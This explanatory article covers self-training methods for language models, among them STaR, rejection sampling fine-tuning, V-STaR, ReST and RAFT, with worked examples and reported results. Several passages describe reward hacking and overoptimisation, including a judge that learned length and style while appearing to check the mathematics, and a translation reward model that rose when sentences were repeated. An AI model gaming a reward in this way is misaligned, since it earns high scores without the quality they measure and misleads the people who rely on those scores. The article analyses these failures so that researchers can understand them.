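# Iterated rejection sampling and self-training: STaR, ReST and the growth of reward errors over rounds

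## How a model is trained on its own selected outputs

Iterated rejection sampling is a family of methods for training a language model on its own outputs. A developer samples many outputs, keeps the ones that pass a check or score best, fine-tunes the model on those, and repeats the procedure with the new model. Each pass through these steps is called a round. The methods are appealing largely because they need no new human-written answers and are little more complicated to implement than ordinary fine-tuning.

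Suppose a model has to work out how many pencils Mia has left after buying four boxes of twelve and giving away fifteen. The developer samples eight solutions from the model, with enough randomness that they differ. Three end in 33, which matches the answer key. The other five are wrong; one adds twelve and four, and another doesn't subtract the fifteen. The developer discards those five, does the same for a few thousand other problems, and fine-tunes the model on the remaining solutions. In the second round, the new model attempts the same problems, and perhaps five of its eight pencil solutions now end in 33.

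Suppose, though, that one of the three kept solutions contains errors in its steps. It calculates 4 × 12 as 38, then subtracts 5 instead of 15, and still gets the correct answer of 33 because the two errors cancel. Its final answer matches the answer key, so the model trains on it along with the two sound solutions.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran a round of this kind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the human-written solutions, then used it to sample 100 new solutions per problem. They dropped solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, kept one for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the human-written and remaining sampled solutions together. Test accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. On average,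 53.3 of the 100 solutions per problem were correct, but only 5.25 were distinct. A high pass rate does not mean that a round will improve the model much. The 33-billion-parameter model averaged 88.7 correct solutions per problem but only 2.78 distinct ones, and its test accuracy was 54.6% before the round and 54.5% after.

### Basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A *policy* is the model treated as a probability distribution over outputs y for each prompt x, written π(y|x). Judging by the sample above, the starting policy gives a probability of about 3/8 to pencil solutions that end in 33. *Supervised fine-tuning* raises the probability of target texts that the developer supplies, such as a teacher's worked solutions. Rejection sampling fine-tuning does the same with the policy's own surviving samples as the targets, and discards the failed ones. Li, Sun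 and Deng (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* that reinforcement learning with a verifier differs because its updates also lower the probability of outputs that score below a baseline.

The *filter* decides which samples are kept. A *verifier* is a filter that marks an output right or wrong, such as an answer key for the pencil problem or unit tests for a program. Many tasks, such as writing summaries or giving advice, have no such check. For these, developers collect pairs of outputs in which people have marked the better one, and train a *reward model* on the pairs to score any output. Reward models make mistakes. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the reward model's accuracy on validation pairs was about 73% for summaries and 70% for assistant replies, compared with 50%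 for random guessing.

The score used for selection is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for something the developer cares about but cannot easily measure. To check whether the proxy is misleading, experimenters need a *gold reward*, a second measure that they treat as the truth. It usually comes from human raters or a larger reward model. For the pencil problem, the proxy might be whether the answer matches 33, and the gold reward might be a teacher's mark for the whole working. The solution whose errors cancel out would then get full marks under the proxy but fail under the gold reward.

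*Best-of-n* means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, such as the best of eight draft summaries. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the same generate-and-score procedure as rejection sampling, without the fine-tuning step.

*KL divergence* measures how far one policy has moved from another. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over outputs of the new policy, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the round worked perfectly on the pencil problem, the new policy would write only solutions ending in 33, in their old proportions. Each would be 8/3 times as probable as before, so the divergence would be ln(8/3), or about 0.98 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of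 ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 nats for n = 8. The actual divergence can be much smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a bound from the probability that the starting policy gave to the selected output. This bound falls to zero as that probability approaches one, because the samples are then nearly all the same and choosing among them barely changes the policy.

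### What "rejection sampling" means

Statisticians use rejection sampling to draw from a distribution p that they cannot sample directly. They draw a candidate y from an easier distribution q and accept it with probability p(y) / (M·q(y)), where M is a constant large enough to keep that ratio at or below one. The accepted draws follow p exactly.

Most language-model papers use the term "rejection sampling" more loosely. Liu and colleagues show how the looser sense relates to the strict one. Their target is the starting policy reweighted by reward, π(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) up to a normalising constant. This policy maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. They sample from it by accepting each candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates. For example, take four answers with rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5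 and 0.2, from a worked example by Lambert. At β = 0.5, the default in Liu and colleagues' paper, the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.45, 0.67 and 0.37. At β = 0.05, the second-best answer is accepted about one time in fifty. As β approaches zero, only the top answer is accepted, which is what Anthropic's and Meta's papers on their chat models called rejection sampling.

"Keep the best" therefore guarantees nothing about the distribution of the outputs it keeps except that their scores are high. Liu and colleagues warn that it can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without the quality the score is meant to measure, because the procedure does not keep the policy close to its starting point. They advise setting β according to the reward model's accuracy.

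The name "rejection sampling" fits better when a verifier selects the outputs. It accepts each output with probability one or zero, so the accepted outputs follow the old policy restricted to outputs that pass. These include the solution to the pencil problem whose errors cancel out. Deduplication and imperfect fine-tuning then move the trained model away from that distribution.

*Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) also uses the term "rejection fine-tuning", but with samples from a separate teacher model such as GPT-4, which is a way of copying a stronger model. The loops discussed here sample from the model being trained.

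### Self-training and Expert Iteration

Training a model on its own labels is a much older idea than language models. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) survey the classical version in *Self-Training* and count it among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. A classifier that sorts photographs, for example, first learns from a small labelled set. It then labels the unlabelled photographs, and the developer adds to the training set only those on which its confidence exceeds a threshold. A new classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until no remaining photograph qualifies.

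Retraining can improve the classifier only because the threshold limits which photographs it labels in each pass. Amini and colleagues note that if the classifier labelled every photograph in the first pass, retraining would produce one that performs identically. But a classifier that has seen few examples may be confident and wrong, so mislabelled photographs can pass the threshold and help to train the classifier that labels the next batch. The survey describes the result as a snowball effect.

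Expert Iteration corrects a model using a search, which is a better guide than the model's own confidence. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used it to train a program for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A tree search chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations from the current position, which was slow but found strong moves. A neural network learned to imitate the search's choices, so it could propose a good move without looking ahead. The network's proposals then guided the next search towards promising moves, which gave the network better play to imitate.

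Both the search and the network improved. Search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without one, whereas doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a tournament champion, when each side ran 10,000 search iterations. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, applied the same scheme to Go. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes the method as a form of approximate policy iteration, an older reinforcement learning scheme that alternates between improving on the current policy and fitting a new policy to the improvement.

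Anthony and colleagues observe that the speed of learning depends on the gap between the slow expert and the fast apprentice. Learning in the language-model loop depends on the same gap, where the expert samples eight answers and checks them, and the apprentice samples one. On the pencil problem, a single sample matches the key three times in eight, while at least one of eight independent samples matches it about 98% of the time. Fine-tuning moves the single-sample rate towards 98%. Once the policy gets the problem right on every attempt, the gap is gone and the policy has nothing left to imitate.

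The analogy with Expert Iteration is imperfect. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) name it as the inspiration for *STaR*, which trains a model on reasoning that reaches the right answer, but they note that their own "expert" is fixed, since the answer key is the same in every round. Most filters on language can also make mistakes, whereas the rules of Hex always identify the winner correctly.

### Why the filter matters more than a label

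A policy that trains on a random selection of its own samples learns, on average, to be what it already was. Li and colleagues put this in terms of the data processing inequality, a theorem according to which no processing of data can create information about the data's source. Let X be what the developer wants the model to learn (here, which solutions are right), let Z_t be the model after t rounds, and let I stand for mutual information. If everything in the next training set comes from Z_t and from chance, then

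I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

A signal S from outside the model, such as an answer key, loosens the bound:

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

Filtering adds the information about the goal that the selection signal provides and the model doesn't already contain. Random sampling gives the filter different outputs to choose from, but no information about which is right. Unless the developer adds fresh human data, new information about the goal can enter only through the filter.

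To test whether the reward model's selection helps, Lambert suggests running each experiment twice, once with the samples that the reward model picked and once with the same number picked at random. If the first run does no better than the second, the selection did not help on those problems.

The inequality limits information, but accuracy can still rise because a model can contain knowledge that a single sample fails to use. If three in eight solutions to the pencil problem end in the correct answer, 33, and the wrong answers scatter, then 33 is the most common answer, and training on the most common answer would raise accuracy without an answer key. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) model such gains using the difference between how well a language model solves problems and how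 well it judges solutions. They fit their model to experiments to estimate where improvement stops.

The gains may also reverse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran 15 rounds of a system in which one model writes maths problems and another trains to match its own majority answers. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4 and declined through round 15. Their system uses reinforcement learning and generates its own problems, so the round numbers do not apply to a loop with a fixed problem set.

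Errors in the filter do more harm than errors in ordinary training labels because they recur on every output of the same kind. An annotator's typo spoils only one example and is unrelated to what the model tends to write. In the pencil example, the solution with the cancelling errors was one of eight samples and became one of three training texts. A model that reproduced those texts in proportion would write it a third of the time instead of an eighth. In the next round, which samples from that model, the same answer key accepts the solution again, and nothing in the loop reduces its share. A reward model that scored the faulty solution highest would do more harm, because best-of-eight would keep only that solution.

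This makes the kind of error more important than the amount. Li and colleagues had a language-model judge score 1,000 responses against lists of requirements, 16 times each, and all 16 scorings agreed on every item for only 24% of the responses. They report that training with this judge still worked well and generalised to new tasks. They attribute this to the judge's mistakes having no consistent direction, so that they cancelled out over many updates, whereas a consistent bias would have accumulated. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same danger when one model both writes and judges the responses, because its biases then enter twice. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, links selection errors to losses of both diversity and performance.

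A biased reward signal can be hard to notice during training. Li and colleagues describe training a judge of maths, code and logic on correct solutions from one model family and incorrect ones from another. The first family wrote longer solutions, and the judge learned to recognise length and style, though its written reasoning still looked like careful checking of the mathematics. Its training reward kept climbing while its accuracy on a balanced held-out set stalled. Accuracy began to grow again once they rebalanced the data. They give no figures for the episode, but the same pattern is a concern in any loop that selects outputs using a proxy reward. In its worse form, which researchers call overoptimisation, the gold reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. A rising proxy score is therefore not enough to show that repeated rounds are improving the model.

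## STaR: training on reasoning that reaches the right answer

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is a version of this loop that uses an answer key as the filter. Zelikman and colleagues designed it for datasets that contain thousands of questions and answers but no rationales, meaning the written reasoning that leads to an answer. Paying people to write rationales is expensive. Few-shot prompting requires only a few worked examples in the prompt, but in 2022 it usually gave worse results than fine-tuning a model to state the answer directly. STaR needs only about ten written rationales, and the model generates the rest.

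### The algorithm

The inputs are a pretrained model M, a dataset of problems x with answers y, and the worked examples. M_0 is a copy of M. Round n then has five steps:

1. *Generate.* M_{n−1} reads the worked examples and a problem, then writes a rationale and an answer. It makes one attempt per problem, choosing the most probable token at each step.
2. *Rationalize.* M_{n−1} reads the same problem with the correct answer marked as a hint, and writes a second rationale and answer.
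3. *Filter the unaided attempts.* The developer keeps those whose answer matches the key.
4. *Filter the hinted attempts.* The developer keeps a hinted attempt only if the unaided attempt at that problem failed and the hinted one gives the correct answer.
5. *Retrain.* The developer fine-tunes the original model M on both sets of kept rationales. The result is M_n.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

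Step 5 starts from M instead of M_{n−1} to avoid overfitting. Each fine-tuned model is therefore used only to generate the next training set, and only text passes from one round to the next. A faulty rationale can still survive if the model trained on it writes something similar in the next round and reaches the right answer again. Zelikman and colleagues usually began with 40 training steps and increased the number by 20% each round, which comes to about 7,900 steps by round 30.

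Most of the experiments used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. One question GPT-J initially got wrong was how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. The choices are "reproduce", "bark", "do many things", "clone" and "jump up". Step 3 drops the failed attempt. In the hinted prompt, the word "CORRECT" appears beside "bark". GPT-J now writes that the answer must be a way for a dog to communicate with another dog, that dogs bark to communicate with each other, and that the answer is therefore "bark". This answer matches the key, so step 4 keeps the new reasoning.

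The developer then removes the hint. The training prompt lists the five choices with none marked, and the target text is the rationale and answer that GPT-J wrote with the hint. Fine-tuning thus teaches the model to produce this reasoning from the question alone. In the next round, the model attempts the question without a hint.

### Why failed problems need a hint

Without the hinted attempts, a problem enters the training set only if the model already solves it, so the model can learn to solve a failed problem only by training on other problems. Once the model solves no new problems in a round, the next training set is much like the last one and improvement ends.

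Without rationalization, GPT-J generally remained poor at adding numbers of a given length until it was good at adding numbers one digit shorter. With rationalization, it learned to add numbers of several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

The difference lies in which distribution the rationales come from. The probability that a model reaches answer y is a sum over all the rationales r it might write:

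p(y|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) · p(y|x,r).

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, describe step-by-step reasoning in the same way, with the rationale as a hidden variable between question and answer. An unaided attempt draws r from p(r|x). If the model has one chance in a thousand of reaching the right answer, the developer needs a thousand random samples on average to get one that passes. By Bayes' rule, the rationales that pass follow the distribution

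p(r|x,y) = p(r|x) · p(y|x,r) / p(y|x).

Rationalization tries to sample from p(r|x,y) directly by putting y in the prompt, so one attempt can replace the thousand. (Zelikman and colleagues also relate the method to policy-gradient reinforcement learning.)

The hinted prompt only approximates this distribution. In the formula, the factor p(y|x,r) gives little weight to a rationale that doesn't lead to y, but a model that can see the hint may write such a rationale and then copy the answer. Another of GPT-J's problems asks where in an American town the courthouse is likely to be. With "center of town" marked as correct, GPT-J wrote that the capital city is the location of the capital of a state, and that the answer is therefore the center of town. The filter accepts this rationale because the final answer is correct, but on a hinted attempt a correct answer shows little more than that the model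 repeated the hint.

Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that one common pattern among the hinted rationales "resembles template-matching more than reasoning". In some experiments they also trained on prompts that still contained hints, so that the model would not lose the ability to use them. The model then learned that the hint is always the answer. For a question about a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it argued that people wait for flights at airports but concluded that he was at the train station. Zelikman and colleagues also warn that STaR amplifies any bias that helps to match the answer key, and that hints make this worse by drawing out biased answers that the model might not have reached unaided.

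### The GPT-J experiments

In the arithmetic experiment, GPT-J added two numbers of one to five digits. Its rationale was a scratchpad in which it worked through the columns and recorded each carry. Each round used 10,000 problems from a pool of 50,000. After 16 rounds, accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without rationales. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many sums with nine and ten digits, which it had never seen, but training became less stable. A mistake in the scratchpad nearly always produced a wrong total, so on this task checking the answer was also a good way to check the reasoning.

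The other two experiments, on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, used questions in ordinary language. CommonsenseQA has 9,741 multiple-choice training questions with five options each.

| GPT-J accuracy | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few-shot prompting with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

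On CommonsenseQA, the best result is close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. The figures are for the best round on the development set, so they are probably a little high.

Rationalization seems to have helped mostly by enabling the model to solve more problems without a hint. With rationalization, the final model trained on unaided solutions to 78.2% of the problems, compared with 69.7% without it. Hinted rationales covered only another 8.5% of the problems.

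A less prominent choice, including the worked examples in the fine-tuning prompts, mattered about as much. The runs that scored 68.8% and 72.5% included them. Without them, the scores were 60.9% and 69.9%. STaR with neither hints nor worked examples in training was therefore hardly better than fine-tuning on the answers alone.

Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one. They also preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones, but this is weak evidence that STaR's rationales were good, because the human-written set was poor and contained "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times.

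On GSM8K, rationalization made little difference. Hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training problems, and the run that used them lasted ten rounds longer than the run without them, so even the 0.6-point gain may have another cause. The final model still failed to solve most of the training problems.

Zelikman and colleagues state two conditions for the method to work. First, the starting model has to do better than chance with few-shot prompting, or the first round produces nothing useful to keep. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic. Second, the task should be hard to get right by guessing. Suppose a model reasons correctly to the answer on 40% of problems and guesses on the rest. With yes-or-no questions, half of the guesses are correct, so 30 of every 70 kept rationales end in a lucky guess. With five options, 12 of every 52 do, and with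 open-ended numerical answers, almost none do.

### Many solutions in one round

Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is simpler than STaR. Yuan and colleagues ran a single round on GSM8K without hints, drawing up to 100 samples per problem instead of one. Like rationalization, repeated sampling can produce correct solutions to problems the model usually gets wrong. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts yield at least one correct solution about 63% of the time. RFT also keeps the human-written solutions in the training set, so problems the model never solves still provide training examples. STaR was designed for datasets without such solutions.

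Yuan and colleagues varied the number of samples and found that accuracy depended on how many distinct solutions they obtained. With one sample per problem, LLaMA-7B produced 1.17 distinct solutions on average, compared with 5.25 with 100 samples. Three samples were enough to beat fine-tuning on the human solutions by about 2 points, and each further doubling added less. Including duplicates gave similar accuracy but made training take much longer. They counted solutions as distinct even if they differed only in the order of terms, such as 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7.

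Pooling solutions from several models gave about 13 distinct solutions per problem. LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% accuracy when trained on this pool, compared with 41.7% when trained on its own samples. Some of the pooled solutions came from larger models, so part of this gain may come from copying a stronger model.

### Learning from the failures

Both STaR and RFT discard wrong solutions. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a second model, called a verifier, which scores solutions at test time, when there is no answer key. Unlike an answer key, the verifier can be wrong.

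The policy trains much as in STaR, except that it samples 16 solutions per problem in each round and keeps the correct solutions from all earlier rounds. The verifier trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The eight pencil solutions would give 15 pairs. The solution whose errors cancel out would be the preferred one in five of them, so the verifier would learn to favour it over solutions that reach wrong answers.

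Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits a model to such pairs. Let G be the policy after ordinary fine-tuning on the original data, V the verifier, which starts as a copy of G, and y⁺ and y⁻ the correct and incorrect solutions. The loss for one pair is

−ln σ( β ln[V(y⁺|x)/G(y⁺|x)] − β ln[V(y⁻|x)/G(y⁻|x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how closely V stays to G. The loss falls as V raises the probability of the correct solution, relative to G, more than that of the incorrect one. At test time, the policy writes many solutions and the developer takes the one to which V gives the highest probability.

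Hosseini and colleagues ran three rounds on Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They report accuracy 6 to 17 points higher than earlier self-training and verifier methods on maths, and 4 to 12 points higher on programming. The comparison with self-training is uneven because V-STaR chose the best of 64 solutions, while the STaR-style baseline gave only one. Majority voting is a fairer comparison because it also uses many solutions, taking the most common answer. V-STaR also beat majority voting on GSM8K, though its lead began to shrink beyond 64 solutions.

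Repeating the rounds also helped, as three rounds of 16 samples gave better results than one round of 48. On the programming task, successive verifiers improved more than successive policies, and a fourth round added only 0.3 points. Hosseini and colleagues also used the verifier inside the loop to pick the best eight of the correct solutions for the next round, but this brought no substantial gain.

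### Rationales for ordinary text

STaR, RFT and V-STaR all need problems with known answers. Quiet-STaR removes this requirement by having the model write rationales while it reads ordinary text, and rewarding those that make the next words easier to predict. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah, 2025) describes Quiet-STaR as an extension of STaR to a large internet corpus, intended to teach more varied reasoning than curated questions allow. Quiet-STaR trains with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the probability of each sampled rationale according to its reward. It is therefore related to rejection sampling fine-tuning but is not a form of it.

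Xiang and colleagues argue that published solutions to hard problems rarely record how anyone found them, which limits ordinary text as a guide to reasoning. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose solution takes a few sentences. Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it, mostly by experimenting with the geometry. A STaR loop is likely to have a similar limitation if its worked examples are finished solutions, since the model imitates their style and nothing rewards it for exploring and abandoning a wrong approach.

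### STaR in 2025 and 2026

Later reasoning models write much longer rationales, which usually come from online reinforcement learning, but STaR is still used as one stage of their training. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Kimi k1.5 used STaR to expand their fine-tuning data. It also reports that both Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 went through a STaR stage to deal with rationales that were too long or mixed several languages.

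Koh and colleagues reran STaR on newer models, mainly the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and their results cast doubt on parts of the original method. On all six datasets in their main comparison, continuing from the previous round's model gave higher accuracy than restarting from the base model. The average gain was about 8 points, but most of it came from one dataset of causal reasoning questions, where accuracy was 94.2% instead of 53.4%. The average gain on the other five was about 2 points. Rationalization lowered accuracy on maths problems enough that they turned it off for those problems.

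STaR still needs a capable starting model. None of the STaR methods tested improved Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, so the GSM8K experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B instead, which is stronger at maths. With that model, STaR reached 76.0%, compared with 61.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

STaR's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was less consistent than in 2022. On CommonsenseQA, STaR scored 72.2% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 71.8%, but STaR used about 120 times as much computation. On a set of adversarial language-inference questions, STaR scored 3 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning.

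STaR spends some of its computation on problems the model can already solve. On a set of science questions, Koh and colleagues found that the easier ones entered training 10 to 13 times in ten rounds and the harder ones only once or twice. Their method, AdaSTaR, prioritizes problems it has not sampled recently and, among those, the ones the model failed most often. Used alone, favoring hard problems increased the number of kept solutions with faulty reasoning by 9% on average, as judged by GPT-4o. AdaSTaR therefore repeats more of the easier problems while the model is weak. It matched or beat every other method tested on all six datasets and used 58.6% less training computation, on average, than the most accurate alternative.

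*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) used STaR as a baseline, training six Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on competition mathematics for three rounds. Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 49.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 40.7% to 43.2% for the 4-billion-parameter one, but fell from 41.4% to 38.2% for the smallest Qwen model. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points for the three Llama models.

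Their main concern is overconfidence. They argue that a model trained only on successful reasoning never learns how it differs from failed reasoning. They measured overconfidence with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right. Their results only partly support the argument. STaR increased the error from 0.093 to 0.273 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but slightly reduced it on the 8-billion-parameter one and barely changed it on the Llama models.

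EPICAR, like V-STaR, uses the failed solutions, but it needs no second model. The policy trains on its correct solutions and learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is right. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced calibration error from 0.179 under STaR to 0.131, with almost the same accuracy. For the smallest Qwen model, accuracy was 4 points higher than under STaR, but calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.297.

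## ReST and RAFT: training on outputs that a reward model scores highly

STaR and similar methods need an answer key. ReST and RAFT, two methods from 2023, use a reward model instead, so they can handle tasks such as translation and open-ended conversation. Because a reward model gives a score rather than a pass or a fail, the developer also has to decide how high an output must score to be used for training.

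### The ReST algorithm

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, introduced the method in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* and tested it on machine translation. ReST starts from a policy fine-tuned on human translations. A round then has two kinds of step:

1. *Grow.* The policy writes many translations of each source sentence. The developer pools them with the human translations, and the reward model scores everything in the pool.
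2. *Improve.* The developer keeps the translations that score above a threshold and fine-tunes the policy on them until its average reward on held-out sentences stops rising. The developer then raises the threshold and repeats this step, continuing from the policy just trained.

After training at the last threshold, the resulting policy generates the translations for the next Grow step. Sampling millions of translations takes a lot of compute, so ReST runs several Improve steps on each pool.

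Let R(x,y) be the reward for translation y of sentence x, and let τ be the threshold. The filter is

F(x,y;τ) = 1[R(x,y) > τ],

which equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Each Improve step minimises the weighted loss

J(θ) = E_{(x,y)∼D_g}[ F(x,y;τ) · L(x,y;θ) ],

where D_g is the pool, θ stands for the policy's parameters, and L is the loss on one translation. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, L is −ln π_θ(y|x). A translation that passes counts in full and one that fails doesn't count at all. At a threshold of 0.7, a translation that scores 0.71 therefore has as much weight as one that scores 0.98. Raising the threshold brings back the difference between them, because the higher-scoring translation stays in the training set for more steps.

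Gulcehre and colleagues scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and took their thresholds from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Suppose a policy has translated three sentences four times each. With invented scores, the number of translations that survive each threshold is as follows:

| Source sentence | Scores | > 0.7 | > 0.8 | > 0.9 | > 0.95 | > 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
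| A greeting | 0.995, 0.97, 0.92, 0.86 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A news sentence | 0.96, 0.88, 0.74, 0.31 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A proverb | 0.78, 0.41, 0.26, 0.13 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The training set shrinks from eight translations to one, and the proverb drops out after the first threshold. Language models overfit small datasets quickly, so each Improve step uses a lower learning rate than the one before.

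The 12 scores average 0.68, just below the first threshold. Gulcehre and colleagues always set the first threshold above the policy's average reward, so a policy that exactly reproduced the translations that pass it would have a higher average reward than the old policy. This guarantees improvement only in the reward model's score, and only if fine-tuning imitates those translations well.

The human translations stay in the pool to keep the policy from drifting too far from human text, but they go through the same filter. If the reward model gives the human translation of the proverb 0.6, that example is dropped at the first threshold. As the threshold rises, the filter removes more of the human translations, so they restrain the policy less.

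### Reward scores and human ratings

The experiments covered three translation datasets: IWSLT 2014 (German to English), WMT 2020 (Chinese to English) and an internal set called Web Domain (English to Chinese). The reward model was Metric X, which scores a translation from the source sentence alone, without a human translation to compare it with. For IWSLT, the policy wrote 100 translations per sentence, or 16 million in each Grow step. The average rewards on this dataset, shown on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

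| Training method | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human translations | 70.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 |

Training on the whole pool without a filter added only 1 point to the supervised score, while filtering with rising thresholds added another 5.9. Selection therefore produced most of the gain, as expected if a policy learns little from unselected samples of its own output. A second Grow step added 5.3 points on IWSLT but only 0.8 on Web Domain. The run with two Grow steps used 32 million samples and the online PPO run used 24 million, so the 77.8 from a single Grow step is safer to compare with PPO's 71.6.

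Gulcehre and colleagues also tried several losses from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset instead of sampling continuously. The ordinary supervised loss gave the highest reward. They used the same reward model to select the training data, pick the best checkpoint and measure the result, so these figures can't show whether the policy learned to exploit the reward model.

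Best-of-n sampling at test time raised the reward further. With three Improve steps and n = 200, ReST reached the maximum score and outscored the human translations. The reward model could then measure no further improvement, even though the translations might still have had flaws.

For a more independent measure, human raters compared two translations of a source sentence, one from the supervised policy and one from a ReST policy, and scored each from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant scored significantly higher than supervised training, so some of the gain in reward reflected better translation. But the raters ranked the variants differently from the reward model. They scored a variant with a single Grow step highest, even though a second Grow step raised the reward further. They also gave high scores to a variant whose loss included a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, although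 it didn't have the highest reward.

Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the reward model, which they found generalised worse as the policy moved away from its starting point. When they tested it beforehand on shuffled and repeated sentences, repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score whether or not the translation was good. The reward model was also much less consistent on poor translations than on good ones, perhaps because good translations dominated its training data.

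Inconsistency of this kind can do more damage at higher thresholds, so a stricter threshold does not always give cleaner data. In an invented and extreme example, a batch contains equal numbers of good and poor translations, and the scores of each group are normally distributed. The good translations average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the poor ones average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 4.8% of the good translations and 2.3% of the poor ones score above 0.9, so a third of those kept are poor. Above 0.95, the proportions are 0.04% and 1.2%, and nearly all of those kept are poor.

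### RAFT and ranking within a prompt

RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), described by Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt instead of using a threshold. In each round, the developer draws a new batch of prompts, the current policy generates K responses to each, and the reward model scores them. The policy then trains on the top response to each prompt. The rounds continue until the reward levels off.

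The main RAFT experiment used batches of 2,048 prompts from a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The policy was LLaMA-7B, already fine-tuned on the responses that annotators had preferred. With K = 32, RAFT raised its average reward from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO. The annotators' preferred responses averaged 1.87, so the RAFT policy too scored higher than they did on its reward model.

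Gulcehre and colleagues treat RAFT as a special case of ReST that has one Improve step per Grow step and uses a fixed quantile instead of a fixed threshold. *ReST-EM*, the version of ReST in *Beyond Human Data* (2023), also has one Improve step per round. *ReST-RL* (2025) moves towards online reinforcement learning. It uses the reward to select the beginnings of sampled outputs, and the policy then generates new continuations of them and is trained on those continuations.

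The rule for keeping samples affects which prompts the policy learns from. In the invented batch above, RAFT keeps one translation of each sentence, with scores of 0.995, 0.96 and 0.78. Keeping the three best translations overall would give two translations of the greeting, one of the news sentence and none of the proverb. A global threshold has the same bias towards easy prompts. With either global rule, the policy trains most on sentences it already translates well, and the hardest sentences may provide no training data.

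A global threshold also assumes that scores for different prompts are comparable, which they may not be. Developers commonly train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt by minimising

−ln σ( R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻) ),

where y⁺ is the response that annotators preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function. Adding any amount c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x leaves this loss unchanged, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. The training data therefore can't show whether a score of 0.8 on one prompt is better than 0.7 on another. Ranking within a prompt is unaffected by c(x), but a threshold may accept nearly every response to one prompt and reject every response to another because of it. Dong and colleagues prefer ranking within a prompt for this reason, though they note that global ranking needs fewer samples when scores are comparable.

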